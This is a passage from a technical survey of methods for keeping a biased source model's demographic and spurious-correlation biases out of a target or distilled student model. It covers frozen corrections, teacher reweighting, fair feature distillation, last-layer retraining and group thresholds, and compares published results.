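Freezing the source's weights to protect a correction from fine-tuning usually made the results worse in tests by Jin and colleagues. It reduced the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 in transfer from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in transfer from Gab to Stormfront. In the dialect test, the share of posts correctly passed fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Task accuracy also fell. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier on frozen features is too inflexible to learn the task properly, so it relies on simple spurious cues.

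In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) added a small set of new parameters to BERT, about 1% of its size. To reduce bias, they trained only these parameters on text that included copies with gendered or racial words swapped. They then froze the new parameters and fine-tuned the rest of BERT on the target task.

They tried several forms of added parameters. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, adapters are small modules between the layers, and sparse fine-tuning changes a few of the existing weights. The table shows the results for gender. The stereotype score comes from CrowS-Pairs, on which 50 is ideal. The last column is the gap in true positive rates between women and men when the fine-tuned model identified occupations from biographies.

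| Correction | Stereotype score before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 13.05 |
| All weights debiased, none frozen | 55.0 | 12.86 |
| Adapters, frozen | 53.8 | 13.22 |
| LoRA, frozen | 54.2 | 13.67 |
| Sparse fine-tuning, frozen | 55.3 | 12.04 |
| Prompt tuning, frozen | 51.9 | 11.98 |

Every correction improved the stereotype score, but adapters and LoRA widened the gap in the target. Prompt tuning, the best method, reduced it by only about 8%. Freezing a correction doesn't stop the other weights from learning stereotypes from the biographies.

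The results for race were more encouraging on the task's own data. In a hate speech classifier, all the frozen methods reduced the difference between the false positive rate for posts mentioning race and the overall rate, and prompt tuning reduced it from 1.01 to 0.54. The difference was 1.07 after debiasing all the weights without freezing them, although that method changed the stereotype score for race the most, from 62.3 to 45.6. On the artificial sentences, where the ordinary classifier's score was already close to zero, no method improved the score and several made it worse.

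Agarwal and colleagues hoped that developers could reuse a frozen correction in other tasks. When they applied the corrections for race to a second hate speech dataset, the difference in false positive rates hardly changed. It was 0.34 without a correction and between 0.31 and 0.34 with one. In a test of gender bias where the right answer is always "neutral", prompt tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 2% to 21%, which still left 79% of the answers wrong, and the other methods did not help.

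### Removing a direction from an embedding

When a target uses frozen embeddings, a developer can edit them before training a classifier. For example, the developer can find a direction w that separates two groups and remove each embedding's component along it, as SentDebias does with γ = 1. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and an embedding is (3, 1), the component along w has length 2.6, and removing it leaves (1.44, −1.08). A classifier trained on the edited embeddings can't use the direction w.

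Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, applied this to music. They trained classifiers to recognise ten instruments in one collection of recordings and tested them on another. The bias came from differences between the collections that were unrelated to the task, rather than from demographics, and it reduced accuracy. For instance, most of the organ recordings in one collection were pop or jazz, and probably featured electric organs, while the other had more classical recordings. With OpenL3, one of three audio models they tested, AUROC on one collection was 0.933 for a classifier trained on that collection and 0.806 for one trained on the other.

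They estimated w as the direction that best separated the two collections and removed it. This raised AUROC on the other collection by at most 0.002. Estimating a separate direction for each instrument raised it by up to 0.003, and removing several directions, one for each genre, raised it by up to 0.005.

They also tried a nonlinear transformation of the embeddings before the correction. With it, the largest improvement was 0.017, but 0.011 of this came from the transformation itself.

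Removing w can have such a small effect because a classifier may rely little on it. If c is the cosine of the angle between w and the classifier's direction, then c² is the share of the classifier's squared weights that lies along w. With a cosine of 0.1, removing w removes only 1% of them. A direction can separate two groups very well and still have little influence on the classifier's answers, as Kim and colleagues found when they removed the signal for sex from chest X-ray embeddings. Wang and colleagues also had only 177 to 578 training examples per instrument, fewer than the number of dimensions in many of the embeddings, which makes the estimated directions less reliable.

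### Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

Another approach is to edit the part of the source that produces the bias. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for this part among the 384 attention heads of a CLIP image encoder. The encoder's embedding is a sum of contributions from its parts, so they could compare each head's contribution with CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "female person" and "doctor". They selected heads that responded strongly to a particular demographic description. They tested these heads by replacing each one's output with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied from image to image.

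The study used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. Within each occupation, it measured how strongly the model's answer depended on gender or age, using Cramér's V, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one.

| Heads neutralised | Average V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (gender) | 0.381 | 64.3% |
| Four heads selected for gender | 0.362 | 64.7% |
| Four random heads from the same layers | 0.381 | 64.2% |
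| None (age) | 0.224 | 64.3% |
| Three heads selected for age | 0.222 | 64.5% |
| Three random heads from the same layers | 0.226 | 63.9% |

Yasser and colleagues conclude that gender bias is concentrated in a few heads. The heads they selected clearly had some effect, but 95% of the measured bias remained without them. The comparison with random heads is also skewed towards the selected ones, because Yasser and colleagues kept whichever of 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds reduced V most without lowering accuracy, but averaged the random results over ten draws.

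The effect was much larger in the most stereotyped occupations. The unedited model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses and 13% as doctors. After the edit, it labelled 55% as nurses and 30% as doctors, while the results for male doctors hardly changed. A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors. However, accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the model now labelled more nurses as doctors. For this reason, Yasser and colleagues present their method as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

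The model recognised 89% of young guards but only 45% of older ones, and neutralising the heads selected for age left both figures almost unchanged. Age bias may be spread over many parts of the network, or the method may be poor at finding it. There were only 29 older guards, so this test could easily have missed a small improvement. One head was selected for both gender and age, and neutralising it alone reduced gender bias among doctors but slightly increased age bias among guards.

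## Whether the transfer step can leave the bias behind

A developer who can't correct a biased source can still change what the target learns from it. Ordinary distillation gives all the teacher's answers the same weight. Other methods weight them differently, filter the teacher's features, combine several teachers, or train the teacher to predict the student's errors instead of the correct answers. Copying the teacher's last layer and using mixup to blend examples across genders, both covered earlier, also change the transfer step.

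All these methods need information that the biased teacher can't supply, such as correct labels or a record of each person's group.

### Trusting the teacher less on some classes

After tracing losses in the worst classes to errors the teacher makes confidently, Lukasik and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, AdaAlpha, gives each class y its own imitation weight:

α(y) = max(0, average of [q(y) − mean of the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes])

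The average is over examples of class y, and q(y) is the teacher's probability for that class. Suppose there are 100 classes and the teacher gives the right one 80% on average. The 99 wrong classes then average 0.2% each, so α(y) is about 0.80. If the teacher gives the right class only 10% on average, α(y) is about 0.09. The weight α(y) is therefore close to the teacher's average probability for the right class. When that average is below one half, so is the weight, and at T = 1 the label outweighs the teacher on every example of the class.

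These averages have to come from images the teacher hasn't trained on, because it gets almost all its training images right. On the standard datasets, Lukasik and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images, trained a preliminary teacher on the rest and measured its probabilities on that fifth.

The second remedy, AdaMargin, raises the penalty for mistaking a hard class for an easy one:

Loss = log(1 + Σⱼ [α(j) / α(y)] × exp(zⱼ − z_y))

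The sum runs over the wrong classes j, and z are the student's raw scores. If the right class has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong class 0.8, the ratio is 8. The loss is then the same as if the wrong class's score were 2.1 higher, so the student has to separate the two classes by a wider margin.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for students with the same design as their teachers.

| Data | Classes | Undistilled | Ordinary distillation | AdaAlpha | AdaMargin |
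|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 76.38 | 76.35 | 76.57 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet | Worst ten | 23.64 | 22.02 | 23.22 | 23.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 73.31 | 75.24 | 75.43 | 75.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst ten | 52.12 | 54.65 | 56.42 | 56.62 |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed | All | 43.22 | 45.39 | 48.57 | Failed |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed | Worst ten | 2.33 | 0.87 | 4.20 | Failed |

On ImageNet, both remedies recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the ten worst classes had lost through distillation, but those classes still did slightly worse than in a student trained without a teacher. AdaAlpha worked best on long-tailed CIFAR-100, where it raised both figures above those of the undistilled student. It did not help the worst class in either version of CIFAR-10, or the 100 worst classes in long-tailed ImageNet.

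Training with AdaMargin diverged on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and long-tailed ImageNet. Lukasik and colleagues suspect they had too few examples to estimate its settings. The formula also divides by the class weight α(y), so the loss can become very large when that weight is near zero.

Shuffling AdaAlpha's weights among the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 56.6% to 53.1%, so it matters which classes get which weights. A cruder rule, ignoring the teacher on the hardest tenth of classes, gave 55.8%, which is within run-to-run variation of AdaAlpha's result.

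Lukasik and colleagues tested these remedies on classes, not groups of people. A single weight for a whole class can miss bias within it. Suppose 80% of the doctors in a dataset are men, and the teacher gives the label "doctor" a probability of 90% for the male doctors and 40% for the female doctors. The average across all the doctors is 80%, so with many classes the weight is about 0.8, and the student still learns that women are less likely to be doctors. Separate weights for men and women would avoid this, but they require group labels.

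### Spotting exceptions in the student's early layers

Weights can also vary from one example to the next. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, build on evidence that networks often pick up simple cues in their early layers. They attach a small classifier to an early layer of the student and retrain it after every pass through the data. If this classifier is confidently wrong about an example, the example probably contradicts a spurious cue.

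In a test on Waterbirds, early-layer classifiers misclassified nearly all the birds on unusual backgrounds after one pass through the data. But errors alone are a poor signal, since only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified examples belonged to the worst-served group. Tiwari and colleagues therefore base the weight on confidence as well. Their method, DEDIER, multiplies the teacher-matching loss for each example by:

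w = 1 if the early classifier is right

w = exp(b × cᵃ) if it is wrong

Here c is the difference between the classifier's two highest probabilities, and a and b are settings. On Waterbirds, the best settings were a = 0.05 and b = 4, which make confidence matter less than one might expect from the formula. An error with c = 0.01 gets a weight of 24, and one with c = 0.9 gets 53. Birds on unusual backgrounds had average weights of 39 and 49, depending on the type of bird, compared with 3 and 11 for those on their usual backgrounds.

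AdaAlpha lowers the teacher's influence on difficult classes. DEDIER instead raises it on suspicious examples, because Tiwari and colleagues used teachers debiased with group DRO. If the teacher were biased, it would make more sense to lower its influence on those examples, but they didn't test this.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
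|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 91.4 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Ordinary distillation, α = 1 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| DEDIER | 89.8 | 89.6 | 78.3 | 78.9 |

DEDIER did best among the students, but the comparison may not be fair. The figures for ordinary distillation are identical to Lee and Lee's, so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs. DEDIER's average accuracy on MultiNLI was also 23 points higher, which is a surprisingly large gain from reweighting alone, so differences in training may explain part of it. The MultiNLI figure for DeTT is higher than the 70.2% in Lee and Lee's results. A test on Waterbirds gives better evidence for the central idea, because readings from early layers led to higher worst-group accuracy than readings from the last layer.

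DEDIER needs true labels for the training data, and group labels for a validation set on which to choose the settings.

The earlier hate speech method, from *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), varies the temperature instead of the weight between examples. If the loss has no T² multiplier, raising the temperature on flagged posts would reduce the teacher's influence on them, but lowering α for those posts would have much the same effect and be easier to control. With either method, the developer needs to be able to flag the posts reliably.

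### Pooling the teacher's features over groups

A biased teacher may also have learned features that work equally well for everyone. A model that judges whether a face is attractive, for instance, might rely on face shape as well as skin colour. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, tried to transfer only the shared features, without identifying them directly. Their method, MFD, pools the teacher's embeddings over all groups, in the hope that group-specific features will average out. It then pulls the student's embeddings for each group towards the pool.

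MFD compares whole collections of embeddings, not individual images. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the averages of two collections, P and Q, that any function f from a set of smooth functions can produce:

D(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f over P − average of f over Q)

Developers don't have to search through the functions, because D² can be calculated from similarities:

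D² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

The similarity of embeddings x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose P contains the values −1 and 1, Q contains 0 twice, and 2σ² is 4. Both collections average zero, but D² is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.78, or about 0.13. MMD can therefore detect differences that comparing average embeddings would miss. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

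The full loss is:

Loss = label loss + (λ / 2) × Σ D²(teacher's pool for class y, student's embeddings for group a in class y)

The sum runs over all classes and groups, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Every group in a class has the same target, so the groups must also move closer to one another. With two groups, Jung and colleagues' proof implies that the sum for a class is at least half the squared MMD between the student's embeddings of the groups. If the sum reached zero, the groups' embeddings would have identical distributions within each class, and the equalized odds difference would be zero.

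The pool can still contain the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher places many of one group's positive cases among the negatives, those misplaced cases become part of the target, and the label loss has to counteract them.

Jung and colleagues tested MFD on three datasets:

- CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 in which 80% of the images in half the classes are in colour, and 80% of those in the other half are in greyscale. The groups are colour and greyscale images.
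- UTKFace consists of face photographs. The model sorts them into three age bands, and the groups are four racial categories.
- CelebA has attractiveness as the label and gender as the group.

In the table, the gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups within any class. With two classes, it equals the equalized odds difference.

| Method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | Gap | UTKFace accuracy | Gap | CelebA accuracy | Gap |
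|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.6% | 31.3 | 74.5% | 39.3 | 78.3% | 21.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3% | 34.1 | 76.2% | 41.3 | 78.6% | 22.5 |
| Balanced sampling, no teacher | 82.7% | 7.1 | 75.2% | 38.5 | 79.7% | 5.2 |
| MFD without a teacher | 82.5% | 6.2 | 72.4% | 35.0 | 79.8% | 3.0 |
| MFD | 82.8% | 6.1 | 74.7% | 28.5 | 80.2% | 5.9 |

Ordinary distillation slightly widened the gap each time, while MFD narrowed it and raised accuracy. But most of the improvement on CIFAR-10S and CelebA doesn't depend on the teacher. MFD samples every combination of group and class equally often, and this alone removed about three quarters of the gap on both datasets. The version without a teacher, which pulls the student's groups towards one another, left a gap about half the size of MFD's on CelebA. The teacher clearly helped with both fairness and accuracy only on UTKFace.

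In another experiment, Jung and colleagues trained teachers on increasingly skewed versions of CIFAR-10S but kept the students' data fixed. The teachers became less fair, while the gap in the MFD students stayed almost constant. This is the most direct evidence that MFD can leave a teacher's bias behind.

MFD needs a group label for every training example. In these experiments, the teacher and student also had the same design, so the results don't show whether MFD works on a much smaller student.

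### Combining teachers trained on different groups

Biased teachers can have different strengths. In *MST-KD*, Caldeira, Cardoso and colleagues (2024) trained four face recognition models as teachers, each on photographs of 7,000 people from a single ethnic category: African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. Each teacher did best on its own category and much worse on some others. The one trained on Asian faces, for example, was 89.6% accurate on Asian faces and 70.9% accurate on African ones.

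Each teacher produces an embedding of 512 numbers. Caldeira and colleagues join the four embeddings into a list of 2,048 numbers and train a small network, the adaptor, to compress this list back to 512 numbers from which it can identify all 28,000 people. The student then trains on the same people with this loss:

Loss = identification loss + λ × average of (adaptor's output − student's embedding)²

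The average runs over the 512 numbers, and λ is 10,000. The developer needs ethnicity labels to divide the photographs among the teachers, but the adaptor and the student don't use these labels. Without the identification loss, the student's training doesn't need people's identities either, but accuracy was about two to three points lower.

To test whether specialisation helps, Caldeira and colleagues also trained four teachers, each on a random, ethnically balanced quarter of the people. The table compares the resulting ResNet-34 students.

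| Adaptor | Teachers | Average accuracy | Worst group | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Specialised | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2 |
| One layer | Mixed | 93.2% | 91.4% | 3.7 |
| Two layers | Specialised | 92.8% | 91.3% | 4.1 |
| Two layers | Mixed | 92.7% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Two layers with dropout | Specialised | 92.4% | 91.1% | 3.3 |
| Two layers with dropout | Mixed | 91.9% | 90.7% | 3.5 |

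Specialised teachers slightly improved average accuracy with all three adaptors. They narrowed the gap between groups with only two of them, by half a point or less, and widened it by one point with the third. The test has 6,000 pairs of photographs per group, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

The main experiments did not include a student trained without a teacher. Neto and colleagues' study of synthetic faces, described earlier, offers a rough comparison because it appears to have trained and tested on the same real photographs as the main experiments. Its ResNet-34 trained without a teacher had a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% and a gap of 2.7 points, both better than any student in the table. The training settings may have differed, but these results don't show that four specialised teachers work better than no teacher.

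FairDi, a method for medical images, also distils teachers that each specialise in one demographic group into a single student.

### Using the teacher to predict errors

The methods so far still train the student to imitate a teacher's answers or embeddings. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, give the teacher a different job. By "bias" they mean any systematic error, whoever it affects. For a student that predicts a number, their method works as follows:

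1. Run the student on labelled examples and record its errors (its answers minus the labels).
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. Apply the teacher to the student's own training inputs, which need no labels. Subtract part of each predicted error from the student's current answer, and refit the student to the corrected answers.
4. Repeat until the student stops changing.

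In symbols, the student's new target for an input x is:

f(x) − η × g(x)

Here f(x) is the student's current answer, g(x) is the teacher's prediction of the student's error, and η is the step size. In plain matching, the teacher trains once on the labels and the student copies the teacher's answers.

For example, suppose the right answer is 10 for two groups of people, A and B. The teacher underfits, recovering only 90% of any pattern for group A and 60% for group B. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and η is 1.

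| Stage (invented figures) | Answer for A | Answer for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 9.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| After one correction | 9.90 | 8.40 | 1.50 |
| After two corrections | 9.99 | 9.36 | 0.63 |

In the first correction, the student's error for group B is 6 − 10 = −4. The teacher recovers 60% of it, so it predicts −2.4, and the student's new answer is 6 + 2.4 = 8.4. Each round reduces the remaining error, even though the teacher does not improve. But if the teacher recovered none of the pattern for group B, it would predict an error of zero in every round and the student would never improve.

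Real labels contain noise, and with enough corrections the student would fit that noise too. The refitting step therefore also penalizes complexity in the student. The right size for the penalty depends on the amount of data and noise.

### What the theorem proves

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference between the two methods can be permanent. In their theorem, both models fit curves with a penalty for complexity, like the models that Mobahi and colleagues studied. The teacher's penalty is fixed, so its curves stay too flat however much data it has. The theorem concerns the average squared error in the worst case:

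Plain matching: error ≥ c₁ × R²

Residual-as-teacher: error ≤ c₀ × R² × (σ² / nR²)^(2b / (2a + 1))

Here n is the number of labelled examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, and R limits the size of the true pattern. The numbers a and b describe how quickly the pattern's possible components weaken on the labelled inputs and on the student's inputs. The constants c₀ and c₁ don't depend on n, R or σ².

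If a and b are both 1, the exponent is 2/3, so eight times as many labelled examples cut the upper limit on the new method's error to a quarter. With plain matching, the error stays above a fixed level, whatever penalty the developer chooses for the student. Yamamoto and Wainwright also prove that no method using the same data can improve at a faster rate than residual-as-teacher.

The proof constructs a case in which this happens but does not show how common such cases are. It compares the new method with a student that never trains on labels (α = 1). When the student's examples have labels, ordinary distillation can already correct some of the teacher's errors through the label loss. The theorem is therefore most relevant when the labelled examples differ from the inputs the student will work on.

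An image experiment tested that situation. The labelled data were clear photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the student's inputs were unlabelled photographs that were pixelated or distorted. The teachers were small networks with a bottleneck of 4 or 16 units, which forced them to discard information. Plain matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, while residual-as-teacher did better when it was severe, especially with the narrower teacher. The experiment measured only the student's overall loss, so it doesn't show that the method narrows performance gaps between groups of people.

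The main practical drawback is that the developer has to retrain the teacher in every round. This is impossible if the developer has access only to the teacher's answers, and it could be very expensive if the teacher is large.

### An extension to language models

A language model's answer usually has no single correct label, but a developer may be able to score it, for example by checking the result of a calculation. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) adapts the idea to this case. Its method, IterCaL, assumes reliable scores for answers to one set of prompts (the source prompts) but none for answers to the prompts the student will work on (the target prompts).

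It uses four models: the original teacher, an adjustable copy of it, the student and a pretrained reference model. Each round has these steps:

1. The teacher answers a source prompt. At a random point in the answer, the student proposes an alternative to the teacher's next word.
2. The method picks one of the two words at random, in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. The reference model completes the answer, which then gets a score R between 0 and 1.
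3. The method keeps the result with probability exp((R − 1) / λ), where λ controls how strongly the score counts. If it keeps the result, it adjusts the copy of the teacher to favour the chosen word.
4. The student answers target prompts and trains to match the adjusted copy.

Suppose λ is 1, the reference model gives two words equal probability, and the first word always leads to a score of 1 and the second to a score of 0. The method keeps every result with the first word and 37% of those with the second. The first word therefore appears in 73% of the results it keeps, and the adjusted teacher learns to give it a probability of 73%.

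Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best model its design allows, where the best model has the highest score after subtracting a penalty for departing from the reference model. Their upper bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method needs only one score per round, but the student must write more answers per round as training continues. A thousand rounds would take 1,000 scores and about 1.5 million student answers.

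They also construct a case in which plain matching never reaches the best student. It has eight yes-or-no prompts in two sets of four, and the student can have only one probability of "yes" for each set. The teacher has the ideal probabilities on six prompts and is slightly or moderately off on the other two. The best student answers "yes" 62% of the time on the first set and 50% on the second. A student that matches the teacher ends up at 58% and 57%, because it averages in the teacher's errors. More training doesn't help, but the difference in accuracy is small here. The matching student gets 51.9% of its answers right, compared with 53.1% for the best student.

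The proof that IterCaL avoids this gap assumes that the same adjustment to the teacher is right for both source and target prompts. If the teacher's errors differ between the two, some error can remain, and the upper bound on it grows with answer length. Hu and colleagues leave experiments on actual language models to future work.

### Choosing between the methods

The table sets out what each method needs beyond ordinary distillation and the strongest evidence for what it can remove.

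| Method | What the developer needs | What it has reduced |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAlpha | True labels, including some for examples the teacher hasn't seen | Losses in the worst classes |
| DEDIER | True labels, a debiased teacher and some group labels | Reliance on spurious cues |
| MFD | A group label for every training example | Gaps by race and gender |
| MST-KD | Group labels for training the teachers | Gaps by ethnicity, slightly and not consistently |
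| Residual-as-teacher | Some labelled data and a teacher that the developer can retrain | Overall error caused by a weak teacher |
| IterCaL | Reliable scores for some prompts | Systematic error, in theory only |

MFD has the best evidence of removing a demographic bias despite a biased teacher. But it requires group labels, and a developer who has them can also debias the student without a teacher, which worked better on CelebA. The teacher then mainly helps keep accuracy high, as it did on UTKFace.

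AdaAlpha and residual-as-teacher suit developers who have no group labels. Both move the student away from the teacher and towards the task labels, so they help only if those labels are fairer than the teacher. For example, if the labels were a company's past hiring decisions, either method could move the student towards any prejudice in those decisions. IterCaL depends in the same way on the person or system that scores the answers.

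## Whether a finished student can be repaired

A developer who downloads a released student often doesn't get its teacher or the data used to distill it. The developer can still fine-tune the whole student on rebalanced data, but this requires a suitable dataset and may damage other abilities. Less demanding repairs replace only the last layer, change how the student's scores are converted into decisions, or make small edits to its weights or activations.

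### Refitting the last layer

A classifier can rely on a misleading cue even when its embeddings also contain the right information. The fault then lies in the last layer, which determines how much each feature counts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only that layer:

1. Take a model that someone has trained in the usual way, freeze it and discard its last layer.
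2. Compute its embeddings for a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to those embeddings, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeated the third step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

One of their experiments shows why this can work. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. It could recognise the birds even though it had seen no exceptions in this training. Its earlier training on ImageNet probably helped.

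The table shows accuracy in per cent on the four datasets that Lee and Lee also used.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |

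Refitting did about as well as group DRO, even though it left the rest of the network unchanged and needed group labels only for the small dataset. However, average accuracy fell by up to 5 points, and the models were full-sized and trained without a teacher. A small student may have kept fewer useful features.

The benefit comes mainly from the balance of the new data, according to Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. When their new data had the same group imbalance as the original training data, refitting didn't help. A developer without group labels can approximate balance by giving each example a weight proportional to:

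exp(−γ × p) / number of examples in its class

Here p is the original model's probability for the correct answer, and γ sets how strongly the method favours difficult examples. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues found that the method works mainly because it gives more weight to the smaller groups.

### When a new last layer fails

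Refitting can't work when the embeddings don't separate a group's cases, as in the earlier example of overlapping clusters. Kirichenko and colleagues produced a similar failure with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in the original training data, the network didn't learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to identify them reliably. A new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy when the pairing held in 99% of cases.

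Results on medical images were more mixed. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a network to identify skin cancer. Nearly half the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images to balance the data for refitting and testing.

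| Test images | Original accuracy | With new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before refitting, and that group's accuracy rose by 21 points. But benign images without a patch then became the worst group, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose by only 13 points. The refitted model detected more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

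They also found individual features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change the weight of such a feature, but it can't separate the two signals.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A developer can also leave the student unchanged and use a different cut-off score for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out this method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. To apply it, a developer needs only the model's score and the person's group.

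In the earlier example of a lender, suppose both groups had a threshold of 0.50, and the lender lowers the second group's to 0.42.

| Policy (invented figures) | Approved among those who would repay, first and second group | Approved among those who would not, first and second group | Equalized odds difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90%, 80% | 12%, 8% | 10 |
| Two thresholds | 90%, 90% | 12%, 15% | 3 |
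| Two thresholds and some random decisions | 90%, 90% | 15%, 15% | 0 |

Two thresholds are enough to equalise the true positive rates, a goal that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Removing the other gap is harder because the score is less accurate for the second group. In the last row, the lender ignores the score for one in 26 applicants from the first group and approves a random 90% of those applicants. This closes the gap by making more mistakes about the first group and does not help the second.

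Hardt and colleagues show that this limit is general. Under equalized odds, the worst-served group determines how accurate the decisions can be. They argue that this gives developers a reason to improve the model for that group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that random decisions can treat similar people differently, and that people in one group may be unable to get the odds of approval offered to another.

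Thresholds still compare well with more complicated methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets. Group thresholds applied to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested at each level of equalized odds. The study didn't test images or text, and its result depends on starting with the most accurate model available, which a small distilled student may not be.

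### When the group is unknown

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that privacy law or people's unwillingness to disclose their group can prevent this, and that inferring the group introduces errors.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, build the inference into the model. They train a second output, g(x), to predict the group from the same embedding that the main classifier f(x) uses. The answer is positive when:

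f(x) − t × g(x) ≥ 0

t sets how much the threshold shifts with the predicted group. Both outputs are linear functions of the embedding, so the developer can merge them into one ordinary last layer. The model then needs no group label, although it still adjusts its answers according to the group it predicts.

With a ResNet-50 and the CelebA attributes most closely linked to gender, this reduced the gap in true positive rates from 26.4 to 3.9 points, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. Results on text were less consistent. On Twitter posts, the gap by gender fell from 21.4 to 2.1 points, but accuracy fell from 89.8% to 84.7%. Delaney and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to the small number of positive examples, because using people's true groups didn't reliably improve the results. They trained both outputs together with the network, but a developer could presumably add the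 second output to a frozen student.

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) goes further and uses no group labels. It sorts face embeddings into clusters and sets a threshold for each cluster to maximise the lowest accuracy. The clusters may not correspond to demographic groups, so this doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between those groups.

Delaney and colleagues describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate in many settings for legal or ethical reasons.

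### Adjusting a language model's weights

Thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions, but a language model that writes text has no single score to adjust. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, change the student's weights instead, without its original distillation data. They use pairs of desirable and undesirable answers. In one pair, the good answer is that fortune cookies originated in San Francisco, and the bad one is that they originated in China. The loss on each pair is:

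L = −log P(good) − a × log σ(log [odds(good) / odds(bad)])

P is the student's probability for an answer, calculated as the geometric mean of its word probabilities, and the odds are P / (1 − P). σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a is 0.1. The first term makes the good answer more likely, and the second makes it more likely relative to the bad one.

Ordinary training on this loss could damage other abilities. The method therefore makes a single update that avoids changes to which the student's other outputs are sensitive:

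new weights = old weights − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × ∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The matrix G measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the student's predictions. I is the identity matrix, and β sets the size of the update. The constant λ prevents very large changes where G is close to zero.

For example, suppose the gradient is 1 along two directions, β is 0.1 and λ is 1. If G is 9 along the first direction and 0 along the second, the weights move by 0.01 along the first and 0.1 along the second.

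Calculating G would normally require the original training data, but Shubham and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 examples in a substitute dataset. The table shows the range of results across model sizes and substitute datasets.

| Students | Substitute data | Ethics score improved by | Truthfulness score improved by | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 to 760 million parameters | Two collections of instructions | 5.3–8.6% | 1.6–4.8% | 1.6% |
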